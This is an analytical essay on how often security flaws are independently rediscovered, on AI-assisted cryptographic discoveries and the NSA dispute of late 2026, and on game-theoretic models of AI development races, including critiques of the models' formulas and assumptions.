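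Even the corrected rate is more than twice RAND's, partly because the flaws were different. The flaws RAND studied came from professionals who had chosen them for use in attacks, and about 60 per cent were in closed software, mostly Microsoft's. The other team studied open software, whose code is public, and included flaws reported by anyone, so flaws that are easy to find probably make up more of its sample.

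The two teams also counted different events. RAND counted a flaw when it became public, while Herr and colleagues counted it when a second person reported it before the patch came out. Their 12.7 per cent is therefore not a true yearly rate, although people often treat it as one. More than 60 per cent of the repeat reports on Chrome and Android came within a month of the first. Some of those finders may not have been fully independent, because researchers watch where others are finding flaws and look there too.

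Neither team could detect the case an agency fears most, in which a hostile government finds the flaw and tells nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar criticism of the RAND study. Records can also omit finders who do come forward. Two groups reported Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's page credits only one.

The Shadow Brokers' leak revealed a small part of a real agency's stock of secret flaws. Other people had already found and repaired one of the five serious flaws in the leak. Nobody knows how well those five represent the rest of the stock, and Herr and colleagues warn against relying on the 20 per cent figure.

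### A secret kept for five years

If the chance that somebody else finds a flaw is r each year, the chance that somebody finds it within n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

At RAND's yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent, others find about 25 per cent of flaws within five years. That share rises to about 49 per cent at a yearly rate of 12.7 per cent, and to about 56 per cent at the withdrawn figure of 15 per cent.

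RAND's own results suggest that 5.7 per cent is too low an estimate of the yearly chance that others will find a flaw. At that constant rate, a flaw would last about 17 years on average, but RAND's average was 6.9. An average of 6.9 years fits a yearly chance of about 13 or 14 per cent, at which others would find roughly half of all flaws within five years. The rest of RAND's data fits that rate fairly well, since a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 18 months and only a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The two RAND figures may describe different subsets, because accurate dates existed for only 61 per cent of the flaws. An agency planning to keep a secret for years should still rely more on how long flaws lasted than on the 5.7 per cent.

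The difference between a 5.7 and a 12.7 per cent yearly chance of rediscovery can change whether an agency should keep a flaw secret. Suppose the flaw gives the agency intelligence worth 1 unit a year, and a rival that found it would do 10 units of damage. Keeping it for a year makes sense only if the chance of a rival finding it that year is below 10 per cent, so the agency should keep it at 5.7 per cent and report it at 12.7 per cent. But many finders are friendly and will report the flaw. If only half are hostile, the 12.7 per cent falls to about 6 per cent and the agency should keep the flaw. These sums assume that the agency counts damage to the public as its own. It may not, which is one reason to have other departments on the review board.

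### What AI does to the rate

Both counts date from 2017, before language models could find serious flaws, and there is no comparable count for flaws found by AI. In principle, AI could raise or lower the rate. Suppose a program has 1,000 findable flaws and two teams each find 10 of them at random. The chance that the second team has also found a particular flaw the first team found is 1 per cent. If AI lets each team find 100, the chance rises to 10 per cent. But AI may also make it possible to find flaws that no human would have found. If that raises the number of findable flaws to 10,000 and each team still finds 100, the chance falls back to 1 per cent.

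Teams with the same tools tend to find the same things, so real searches overlap more than random ones would. Herr and colleagues counted many cases in which Google's automatic tester and an outsider found the same flaw, and they point out that criminals are more likely to have a tool that is widely available. AI models that many people can use, or that several companies have trained in similar ways, should increase the overlap. Defenders can use the models too. If they find and patch flaws faster, an agency's secret flaws will become useless sooner, whether or not a rival finds them.

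In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, future machines that could break much of today's cryptography, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose release Anthropic had restricted, worked with one researcher to find the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

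Anthropic could publish with little risk because nobody was using HAWK yet. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. If HAWK had already been protecting bank transfers, publication would have helped attackers until the banks replaced it.

At that price, almost anyone with a similar model could have afforded the search. A weakness like this counts as "nobody but us" only until a rival has an equally good model, so the agency or company keeping it secret has to estimate its lead in AI as well as how hard the mathematics is.

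### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged an immediate move to the new post-quantum cryptography standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. According to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), the agency said leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but it did not name the affected systems.

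The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, some weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the story relied on unnamed sources. The article also relays a report that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough might "melt the internet". Two people familiar with the discoveries told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, which protects much of the web.

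VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause, and wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. By his account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the main forms of encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also wrote that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that by 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports of a pause.

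OpenAI and Anthropic had given their own account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the codes now used online. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The companies did not announce a pause. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reads the statement as pushing back against restrictions on such research.

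The episode shows that two AI laboratories could reach results of this kind within a few months of each other, so a third might be close. It does not prove that AI companies now find the same secrets at the same time. The two companies did not say that they had found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding their exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the second was a week or several months behind the first.

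*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that companies should disclose such discoveries carefully but should not slow down the research. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography and a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, wrote that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

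Outsiders have independently repeated secret discoveries in cryptography, though sometimes only after long delays. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's code-breaking agency, secretly worked out the system now called RSA in 1973, and three researchers in Massachusetts published it in 1977. By 1974, IBM and the NSA knew of a powerful method for attacking ciphers, which academics did not publish until about 1990. IBM had designed a widely used cipher to resist the method but did not disclose this, so the public had some protection without knowing the reason for the design.

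The fear of theft is the best argument for a pause, and Goldwasser's point about independent discovery does not address it. A rival that would need years to find a weakness could get it at once by stealing an American company's files. Suppose that replacing the vulnerable systems takes three years and that a rival has a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a weakness by itself. The chance that it finds one before the systems are replaced is about 27 per cent. If continued American research adds a 5 per cent chance of theft each year, the rival's total chance of getting one rises to about 37 per cent. But if the research also persuades people to finish the replacement in 18 months, the total falls to about 21 per cent.

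These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for continuing depends heavily on how quickly people act on the warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected their own systems to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Other organisations may take much longer, and new encryption will not protect messages that a rival has already recorded.

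## A race model in which capabilities are unknown, private or public

When a company announces a discovery or the discovery leaks, competitors learn something about how far ahead the company is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to artificial intelligence mathematically and finds that such knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues later added luck to the model and concluded that the effect depends on how much luck matters.

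### How the race works

Two states compete to build a powerful technology. Each has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and its performance in the race is x − s, so full precautions lower performance by one unit. If μ is large, the states usually differ so much in capability that cutting precautions rarely changes who wins.

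The winner then uses the technology, and the winner's s is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would ruin both states. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − η, where η, called enmity, is how much less this is worth to the state than its own safe win. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 makes a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. At η = 1, a state considers the two equally bad.

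The state with the better performance does not always win. If it leads by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−md)),

where m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. Suppose two states are equally capable, but one takes every precaution and the other takes none. The reckless one wins 73 per cent of the time at m = 1, 95 per cent at m = 3 and 99.8 per cent at m = 6. Armstrong and colleagues' original model has no luck at all, which corresponds to an infinite m.

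### Three states of knowledge

The equilibrium is easiest to work out without luck. Take μ = 3 and η = 1, and suppose first that neither state knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Both states choose the same s, and each wins half the time. A small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by 1/μ times the cut, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs. The cut also makes the technology more dangerous in the half of cases where the state would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

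ηs / μ = 1/2, or s = μ / (2η).

Here that comes to 1.5, which is more than the maximum, so both states take full precautions and the risk of disaster is 0.

With private information, each state knows its own capability and not its rival's. The stronger state wins, so a state with capability x wins with probability x/μ. If it cuts safety a little, it overtakes rivals that are slightly stronger. Stronger rivals also take more precautions, which brings their performance closer together, so a cut overtakes more of them. Writing s′ for the rate at which safety rises with capability, the balance is

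ηs / (1 − s′) = x,

and the solution is s = x / (η + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak states take risks because they rarely win and have little to lose. In the example, s is x/2 for any state below 2, and stronger states are fully safe. The winner's capability has a probability density of 2x/9, so the risk of disaster is

∫₀² (1 − x/2)(2x/9) dx = 4/27, or about 15 per cent.

With public information, only the gap between the two states matters. Call it Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can draw level by choosing s − Δ, and a victory would then be worth s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − η)s. The leader chooses the highest safety at which the laggard gains nothing by catching up, which is s = Δ/η, again up to 1. Two equal rivals end up with no safety at all. The gap has a density of 2(3 − Δ)/9, so the risk is

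∫₀¹ (1 − Δ) × 2(3 − Δ)/9 dΔ = 8/27, or about 30 per cent.

Public information doubles the risk of disaster on average, but reduces it for some pairs of states. States with capabilities of 2.9 and 2.8 would both be fully safe if neither knew the other's capability, but face a 90 per cent risk once they know how close they are. For states with capabilities of 1 and 0, the risk is 50 per cent under private information and zero under public information, because the stronger state learns that its rival is not close behind.

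Dangerous pairs are also more common under public information. With private information, the winner is risky only if it is weak, so both states must have capabilities below 2, which happens in four ninths of cases. With public information, a pair is dangerous whenever the two capabilities are within one unit of each other, which happens in five ninths of cases. The average risk among dangerous pairs is also higher, at 53 per cent compared with 33 per cent under private information. As μ grows, pairs of weak states become rare much faster than closely matched pairs.

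For μ of at least η + 1, the private risk is (η + 1)² / (3μ²) and the public risk is η/μ − η² / (3μ²). Public information is therefore the riskier condition when

μ > ((η + 1)² + η²) / (3η).

The published article by Emery-Xu and colleagues prints a cube where this formula has its first square, as their drafts did. The cube must be a mistake, because with η = 1 it would put the threshold at 3. The two risks would then be equal at μ = 3, but one is twice the other.

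| | Nobody knows any capability | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 3, η = 1 | 0 | 15% | 30% |
| μ = 6, η = 1 | 0 | 4% | 16% |
| μ = 3, η = 0.5 | 0 | 8% | 16% |
| μ = 1.5, η = 0.5 | 0 | 33% | 30% |

The last row shows that public information can be the safer condition even without luck, when enmity is low and capabilities are close together. Armstrong and colleagues noticed this too. They also allowed for more than two competitors, which usually raises the risk. With five teams, μ = 3 and η = 1, their formulas give a risk of 40 per cent when capabilities are unknown, 50 per cent when they are private and 54 per cent when they are public.

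Enmity is easier to change than μ, which depends mostly on the technology. Bova and colleagues study a promise by every competitor to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner had to donate half its prize to causes that every competitor valued as highly as winning, an enmity of 1 would in effect fall to 0.5. With μ = 3, the risk when capabilities are public would fall from 30 to 16 per cent. Rivals would still have to trust the winner to pay.

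### What luck changes

Cutting safety raises a competitor's chance of winning by less when luck matters more, which corresponds to a lower m. For two equal rivals that know they are equal, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by m/4 times the cut. Each rival balances this gain against the added risk and chooses a safety level of 2/(ηm), up to 1. At an enmity (η) of 0.9, that level is 0.11 when m is 20, 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.74 when m is 3. But laggards, which are more reckless, also win more often as m falls.

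Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the balance between these two effects depends on what the states know. Under public information, only closely matched states have a strong reason to cut corners, and that reason weakens quickly as m falls. Under private information, a state never learns that its rival is too far away to matter, so weak states keep taking risks. In their main figure, which uses μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is safer below about m = 6 and riskier above it, a threshold specific to those settings. The two risks meet again as m goes to infinity, where luck plays no part and both are about 49.5 per cent at the same settings.

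The formula behind the private-information curve does not fit the race being modelled. In that race, luck affects performance only after both states have chosen their level of safety. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022), an early draft, contains a proof that instead adds luck to the rival's capability first and then makes the rival's safety depend on the total. The published article uses the same formula. This makes the rival more careful when it is lucky and less careful when it is unlucky, which narrows the spread of the rival's possible performance and exaggerates the reward for cutting corners.

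The difference is large enough to change the ranking. This example uses the figure's settings with m = 1.5 and assumes that everyone starts with full precautions. Under public information, a state that knows it is one unit behind has an 18 per cent chance of winning. Each small cut in its safety brings a gain of 0.20 times the cut and a loss of 0.18 times the cut, so it cuts. Under private information, the weakest possible state has a 27 per cent chance on average, because some of its possible rivals are nearly as weak. A small cut brings it a gain of 0.25 times the cut and a loss of 0.27 times the cut, so it stays fully safe. Stronger states have even less reason to take risks. The risk of disaster is therefore zero with private information and above zero with public information, the reverse of the order in the figure.

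The same thing happens at a higher m with the numbers used earlier. With μ = 3, η = 1 and m = 3, solving the race with luck correctly included gives a risk of roughly 6 per cent under private information and 16 per cent under public information. The claim that openness becomes safer when decisiveness is low is therefore doubtful, and the crossing at m = 6 is probably an artefact of the formula. The claim that more decisive races are more dangerous holds up better, since the same two risks rise to 15 and 30 per cent when luck is removed.

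Public information stays dangerous when enmity is high because a state that learns it is far behind still gambles on its small chance of winning, since losing would be as bad for it as a disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, by contrast, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader, as long as the competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Whether a laggard becomes more cautious when it learns its position therefore depends a great deal on how much it fears losing.

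In the main version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology is dangerous. These are riskier because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. With μ = 3, η = 1 and no luck, if the winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, safety in the no-information case falls from 1 to 0.75, so the risk of disaster rises from zero to 25 per cent.

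### The space race and South Africa

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, sorted by whether capabilities were private or public and whether the gap was small or large. The space race is their example of a small gap with public capabilities. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress and gave its satellite program little priority. The launch of Sputnik then made Soviet capabilities public. President Eisenhower raised the priority of the Vanguard satellite project, and the United States put a satellite in orbit less than four months after Sputnik.

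The Americans did hurry. Their first attempt, in December 1957, exploded on the launch pad in front of the world's press. But the satellite that reached orbit in January went up on an army rocket that had already flown in a similar form in 1956. Much of the speed therefore came from work done before Sputnik. The race also lacked the model's main danger, a shared disaster, because a failed launch embarrassed the United States but did the Soviet Union no harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the overall risk was lower than in many other races and mention the Challenger shuttle disaster, but that happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon. The case supports the claim that visible progress makes a close rival work faster, but it provides little evidence about whether the rival accepts a higher risk of shared disaster.

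Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa as their example of a small, private gap. The country worked on nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, built six and then dismantled them around 1990. They argue that secrecy prevented a race and a strong international response. They call the first weapon thermonuclear, but all six were simple fission bombs.

Outsiders also knew part of the secret. In 1977 a Soviet satellite found a test site that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari desert. The Soviets told the Americans, and foreign pressure stopped the test. The United States was already suspicious enough to block exports of nuclear fuel to South Africa. But outsiders had no proof that South Africa had finished a bomb. The country could do without a test because its bomb design was simple enough to trust.

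The gap in capabilities between South Africa and its rivals was also large. Emery-Xu and colleagues name the two superpowers as the rivals, and both had thousands of nuclear weapons. None of South Africa's neighbours had a nuclear program it might have lost a race to. In the model, a weak state with private information takes large risks, yet they classify this case as low risk. South Africa also had a different reason for secrecy from the one in the model, since it hid its weapons to avoid punishment. The case does show that a hidden program can leave neighbours with nothing to respond to.

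The large-gap cases are the missile gap, in which the United States built missiles quickly because it wrongly believed it was behind, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states openly agree not to try to catch up. All four cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they can't count as a test of it.

### Races that last longer and beliefs that are wrong

Each state in the model chooses its safety once, without seeing what the other has done, whereas real competitors watch each other and adjust. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a repeated race in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning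 or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last.

Players were about equally reckless when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and when it was 90 per cent, although the researchers had predicted more caution at the higher level. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were more than 80 per cent higher if their opponent had just done so. Players also tended to take fewer risks when ahead, but that result was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

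People in the experiment responded to their opponent's recent conduct, which states in the one-shot model never see. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risks, so the experiment does not show how people behave when a disaster would harm both sides. Other models let firms respond to each other over time, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites one in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

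Capability is also fixed in the model. A state that discovers it is behind can give up precautions, but it cannot spend more money or leave the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this by saying that such races are too short for budgets to grow much, but their own examples suggest otherwise. By their figures, spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 per cent of American GDP by 1944, and NASA took more than 4 per cent of the federal budget in the mid-1960s. In both cases, much of the effect of fearing a rival was to increase what the country spent.

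For the cases in earlier sections, the model's most important assumption is that both states know how capabilities are distributed. Under private information, a state is uncertain about its rival's capability, but its beliefs are right on average, unlike American beliefs about German physicists and Soviet missiles. Suppose that, in the version without luck, a state with a capability of 2 receives a false report that its rival is exactly as strong. Under private information, it would have taken full precautions. If it believes the report and acts as it would under public information, it takes none. The model's comparison of private and public information leaves out such false alarms, which could be worse than either uncertainty or the truth.

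The model also omits the choice of what to reveal. Ding contrasts earlier race models, in which what rivals can see is fixed by assumption, with a model in which a laboratory decides whether to disclose information.

Finally, in this model a disaster is never worse for a state than its rival's victory would be at η = 1. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow it to be much worse. Each of their two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both prefer to pause when losing control would be bad enough, and greater uncertainty about whether the technology can be built makes pausing sensible in more cases. That agrees with the finding that high decisiveness encourages risk, but in their model the danger of racing is fixed and known to everyone.

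### What anyone could know about decisiveness

A race for a new technology happens only once, so no government can measure m by counting how often the reckless side wins. Competitors have to infer m from how predictable the research seems.

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the model to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much a little extra effort would help. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would finish, and decisiveness was presumably higher. The argument about uncertainty is reasonable, but the evidence about safety is weaker. They take the open publication of fission research in the early years as a sign that scientists put safety first, but Leo Szilard thought publication was the dangerous choice because it could help Germany.

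For AI, Emery and colleagues suggest that m is high if progress comes mainly from using more computing power with known methods, because the developer with the most chips can expect to win, and low if progress depends on new ideas that anyone might have. Recent progress has involved both. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that automating AI research will make experiments cheap enough for researchers to explore unfamiliar designs, which makes sudden leaps more likely. That would lower m even while progress sped up. But a leap could also leave one developer so far ahead that luck no longer mattered.

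A rough guess at m may still be useful, because experts can make one by estimating how often a team that takes no precautions would beat an equally able team that takes every precaution. If their answer is below 73 per cent, m is below 1, and in the basic model both states then take full precautions whatever they know about each other. If it is 95 per cent, m is 3, and states with high enmity take serious risks. But each state acts on its own estimate, so a government that believes the smallest lead will decide the race will cut its precautions even if luck matters a great deal.

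## Race models in which progress or stopping is seen late

In the race model in the last section, each competitor makes a single decision about safety. A laboratory must also decide when to release a system and whether to keep developing the next one, and it learns about its rivals' progress and decisions late, if at all.

### Releasing before a rival does

A preemption game is a contest in which moving first is an advantage. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study two firms that improve similar inventions in secret. Progress comes in jumps of random size at random times. Either firm can end the race at any moment by releasing its invention, which in the paper means patenting it. The firm that releases first earns more than it would by releasing second, but waiting may give it something better to release.

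Each firm can see only that its rival hasn't released yet. In the paper's equilibrium, a firm releases its technology once its progress passes a threshold, and that threshold falls over time. The longer the race goes on, the more progress the rival has probably made, so the firm is willing to release with less progress of its own.

A made-up example shows how far the threshold can fall. Suppose each firm makes one advance a year on average, and the sizes of the advances are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1. A firm with progress x earns x + 0.5 if it releases first and x if it comes second, and it discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. By waiting, a firm gains an average of 1 a year from further progress and loses 0.1(x + 0.5) a year to discounting. At the start the rival has nothing to release, so a firm waits until the gain and the loss are equal, at x = 9.5. Very late in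 the race, a firm has to assume that its rival's next advance will trigger a release, which adds an expected loss of 0.5 a year and lowers the threshold towards 4.5.

If the firms could see each other's progress, both would release by the time their combined progress passed 9, which takes five years on average. When progress is secret, the race lasts a little over seven years. A single owner of both firms would wait until their combined progress passed 19.5, which would take about ten years. Secrecy therefore gives the firms more time, though less than they would take if they were not competing.

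The theorem used to compare secret and visible progress contains a mistake. It states that combined progress takes less time on average to pass twice the lower threshold than either firm takes to pass the threshold alone. This is impossible. With a lower threshold of 4.5, at least one firm must have passed it by the time their combined progress exceeds 9. Secrecy does delay release in this example, but the theorem as printed doesn't show that it always will.

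A firm may not even know whether it has a rival. In *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, competitors enter at secret times and reveal their presence only by moving. The pressure to move first both rises and falls over time, and competitors again tend to lose less profit by rushing when entry is secret.

Neither paper models the possibility of a disaster. If the technology is dangerous, the extra years are a point in favour of secrecy only if the firm uses them for testing.

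### How far two firms go when each can see the other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask when two such firms would stop.

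In their model, each firm's technology advances by one unit per unit of time until the firm stops, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which this happens, and it depends only on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both firms have stopped, disaster is no longer possible, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have developed.

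A firm that continues a moment longer raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. If its rival stays where it is, the firm should stop when the hazard rises to equal the growth rate of its profit. Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to find a floor and a ceiling. The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced, which they treat as a monopoly. The ceiling is where a firm would stop if its rival had kept level so far but was about to stop. When stops are visible at once, the leading technology always ends up between the floor and the ceiling.

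In one of their examples, the firms divide a market according to how good their technologies are. A firm with technology x facing a rival with technology y earns a profit proportional to

e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

Here β is how fast the market grows with the firm's own technology, and γ is how strongly market share responds to a technical advantage. The hazard is λ₀e^(κt) when the leading technology has reached t. When the firms are level, a firm's profit grows at the rate β + γ/2, so the ceiling is

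t = (1/κ) ln((β + γ/2) / λ₀).

With β = 0.3, γ = 1, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, this is 2.5 × ln 4, or about 3.5. The floor is the solution of

0.3 + 1/(eᵗ + 1) = 0.2e^(0.4t),

which is about 1.9. It is lower because a firm already far ahead has little market share left to win.

Neither firm goes past the ceiling because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too. At that point, continuing is no longer worth the risk, even against a rival that has stopped. A firm that stops at the ceiling therefore ends the race and keeps a safe income. With the numbers above, both firms stop at the ceiling in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate.

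The ceiling is still far from safe. The cumulative hazard is 0.5(e^(0.4t) − 1), so the chance of a disaster before the firms stop is 44 per cent at the floor and 78 per cent at the ceiling. If market share did not depend on technology (γ = 0), the floor and the ceiling would coincide at about 1.0 and the chance would be 22 per cent. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so a government that cared about everyone else would want them to stop much sooner.

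### When a stop takes time to notice

Suppose now that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The detection rate, ω, is the chance per unit of time that the firm learns of the stop, so the average detection lag is 1/ω. During the lag, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues, because the rival is still developing.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a constant hazard λ = 1 and a discount rate r = 0.1. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate a = 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate b = 0.25. Because the hazard is higher than a, each firm would like to stop immediately if the other does too. In units of current profit, each firm gets 10 if both stop and 1.18 if both race until disaster. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74.

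Racing forever is an equilibrium when the detection rate is below

ra / (λ − a + b),

which here is 1/15. Neither firm then gains by stopping first, although both would be far better off if both stopped. Above that rate, every equilibrium in this example ends in a stop.

A detection rate of 1/15 means an average lag of 15 units of time, although the disaster would come after one unit on average. The rival has only about a 6 per cent chance of noticing the stop before it is too late. Even so small a chance is enough, because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Less patient firms need faster news. If the discount rate is 0.3, the longest average lag that rules out endless racing falls to 5. (That version also meets one of the paper's own conditions, that r exceed a − b, which the original numbers break. All the values used here are finite in any case.)

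Even with fast detection, firms do not stop at once, because each would rather stop second. The firm that holds out longer gets ahead while it waits for confirmation that the other has stopped. In the example with r = 0.1 and a short lag, outlasting the rival is worth about 7.5 times the average lag, while each firm loses about 7.5 for each unit of time in which both continue. When the lag is short, the gain from outlasting the rival is small, so a firm won't hold out for long.

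Fudenberg and Koh prove a more general version of this under a "tail condition". The condition requires that, beyond the ceiling, a rival's progress keeps hurting a firm by at least some minimum amount, and that the hazard and the harm from the rival both stay below some limit. If detection is fast enough, firms then stop in finite time, and their average overshoot of the ceiling is at most of the order of the lag. In the constant-hazard example, the guarantee holds only once the detection rate reaches about 19, and with an average lag of 0.01 it allows an average overshoot of up to 0.18, or 18 times the lag. The result also does not cover the market-share example above, where the hazard grows without limit.

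The model makes two strong assumptions: that news is always true, and that a firm that receives it always believes it. The Soviet government learned at once that the United States was giving up its biological weapons, but some of the people running the Soviet program disbelieved it for about twenty years.

### A rival that may never stop

Fudenberg and Koh extend the constant-hazard example to include firms that keep going whatever their rivals do. Each firm is rational with probability p and otherwise never stops. A rational firm stops once it learns that its rival has stopped, so p measures how far each firm can trust its rival to stop after it does.

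There are two ways for rational firms to avoid the disaster. They can both stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Write J for the value of both stopping at once (10), R for racing forever (1.18) and N for stopping beside a rival that never does (0.74). Let W be the value of carrying on beside a rival that has already stopped until the news arrives, and S the value of stopping first when the rival will follow on hearing of it. With the odds of a rational rival written as ℓ = p/(1 − p), stopping together is an equilibrium when

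ℓ ≥ (R − N) / (J − W),

and stopping first is better than racing when

ℓ ≥ (R − N) / (S − R).

With an average lag of 2, these conditions require p to be at least 8.7 per cent and 17.4 per cent respectively. If trust (p) is below 8.7 per cent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Between the two figures, the firms may stop together at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 17.4 per cent, a firm does better by stopping first, which limits how often two rational firms can keep racing. At p = 50 per cent, the chance that they race forever is at most 4.4 per cent.

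Faster detection raises both W and S. A higher S makes stopping first more attractive, but a higher W makes it more attractive to break an agreement to stop together and to carry on until there is proof that the other firm has stopped. The table shows the expected payoffs when p is about 8.3 per cent.

| Average lag | Both stop at once | Wait for news while a rational rival stops | Stop first | Race forever |
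|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When the average detection lag is 3.3, a firm does better by keeping an agreement to stop than by waiting for proof. At a lag of 1, waiting for proof is better, so the agreement collapses, and the firms race because stopping first is still worse than racing. At 0.5, stopping first is better than racing forever. With these numbers, faster detection therefore does harm when it brings the average lag to between about 2.3 and 0.56, and helps only below that range.

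This result matters in principle, but the example exaggerates its practical importance. If p is 8.3 per cent, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that both firms are rational, and a single firm that never stops is enough to cause the disaster, so disaster is almost certain whatever the lag. Even at a lag of 0.5, the paper's limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is about 90 per cent. Faster detection can create a range where only racing survives if trust is below about 12 per cent, or about 27 per cent with a discount rate of 0.3. Firms that trust each other more than that have little reason to fear this effect.

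Discussing the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes that a slowdown needs both trust and transparency, and calls for tools to check what companies report about their development. The paper's model supports him on both, but trust matters more. At the lowest levels of trust, no detection rate can stop the race. Firms that trust each other can agree to stop together even when detection is slow.

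### Pacing while internal systems stay hidden

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same two economists, models firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, which is less extreme than stopping for good. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster is possible only when the leading system exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and it would again end both firms' profits. The firms are "pacing" if both advance at exactly speed g.

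Suppose first that the firms can see each other's capabilities, that their choices depend only on current capabilities and the state of safety knowledge, and that the hazard is a constant λ once they get ahead of safety. If λ is below (1 − g)(a − b), lasting pacing is not an equilibrium because the firms think the extra profit is worth the danger. If λ is between that value and (1 − g)a, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above (1 − g)a, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. Pacing is therefore hardest to sustain when the firms consider the danger small.

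The paper then adds a deployment lag, L, during which a new system stays hidden inside the company. The system earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the company deploys it. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival notices. The rival then races too but never catches up, because both are now moving at top speed.

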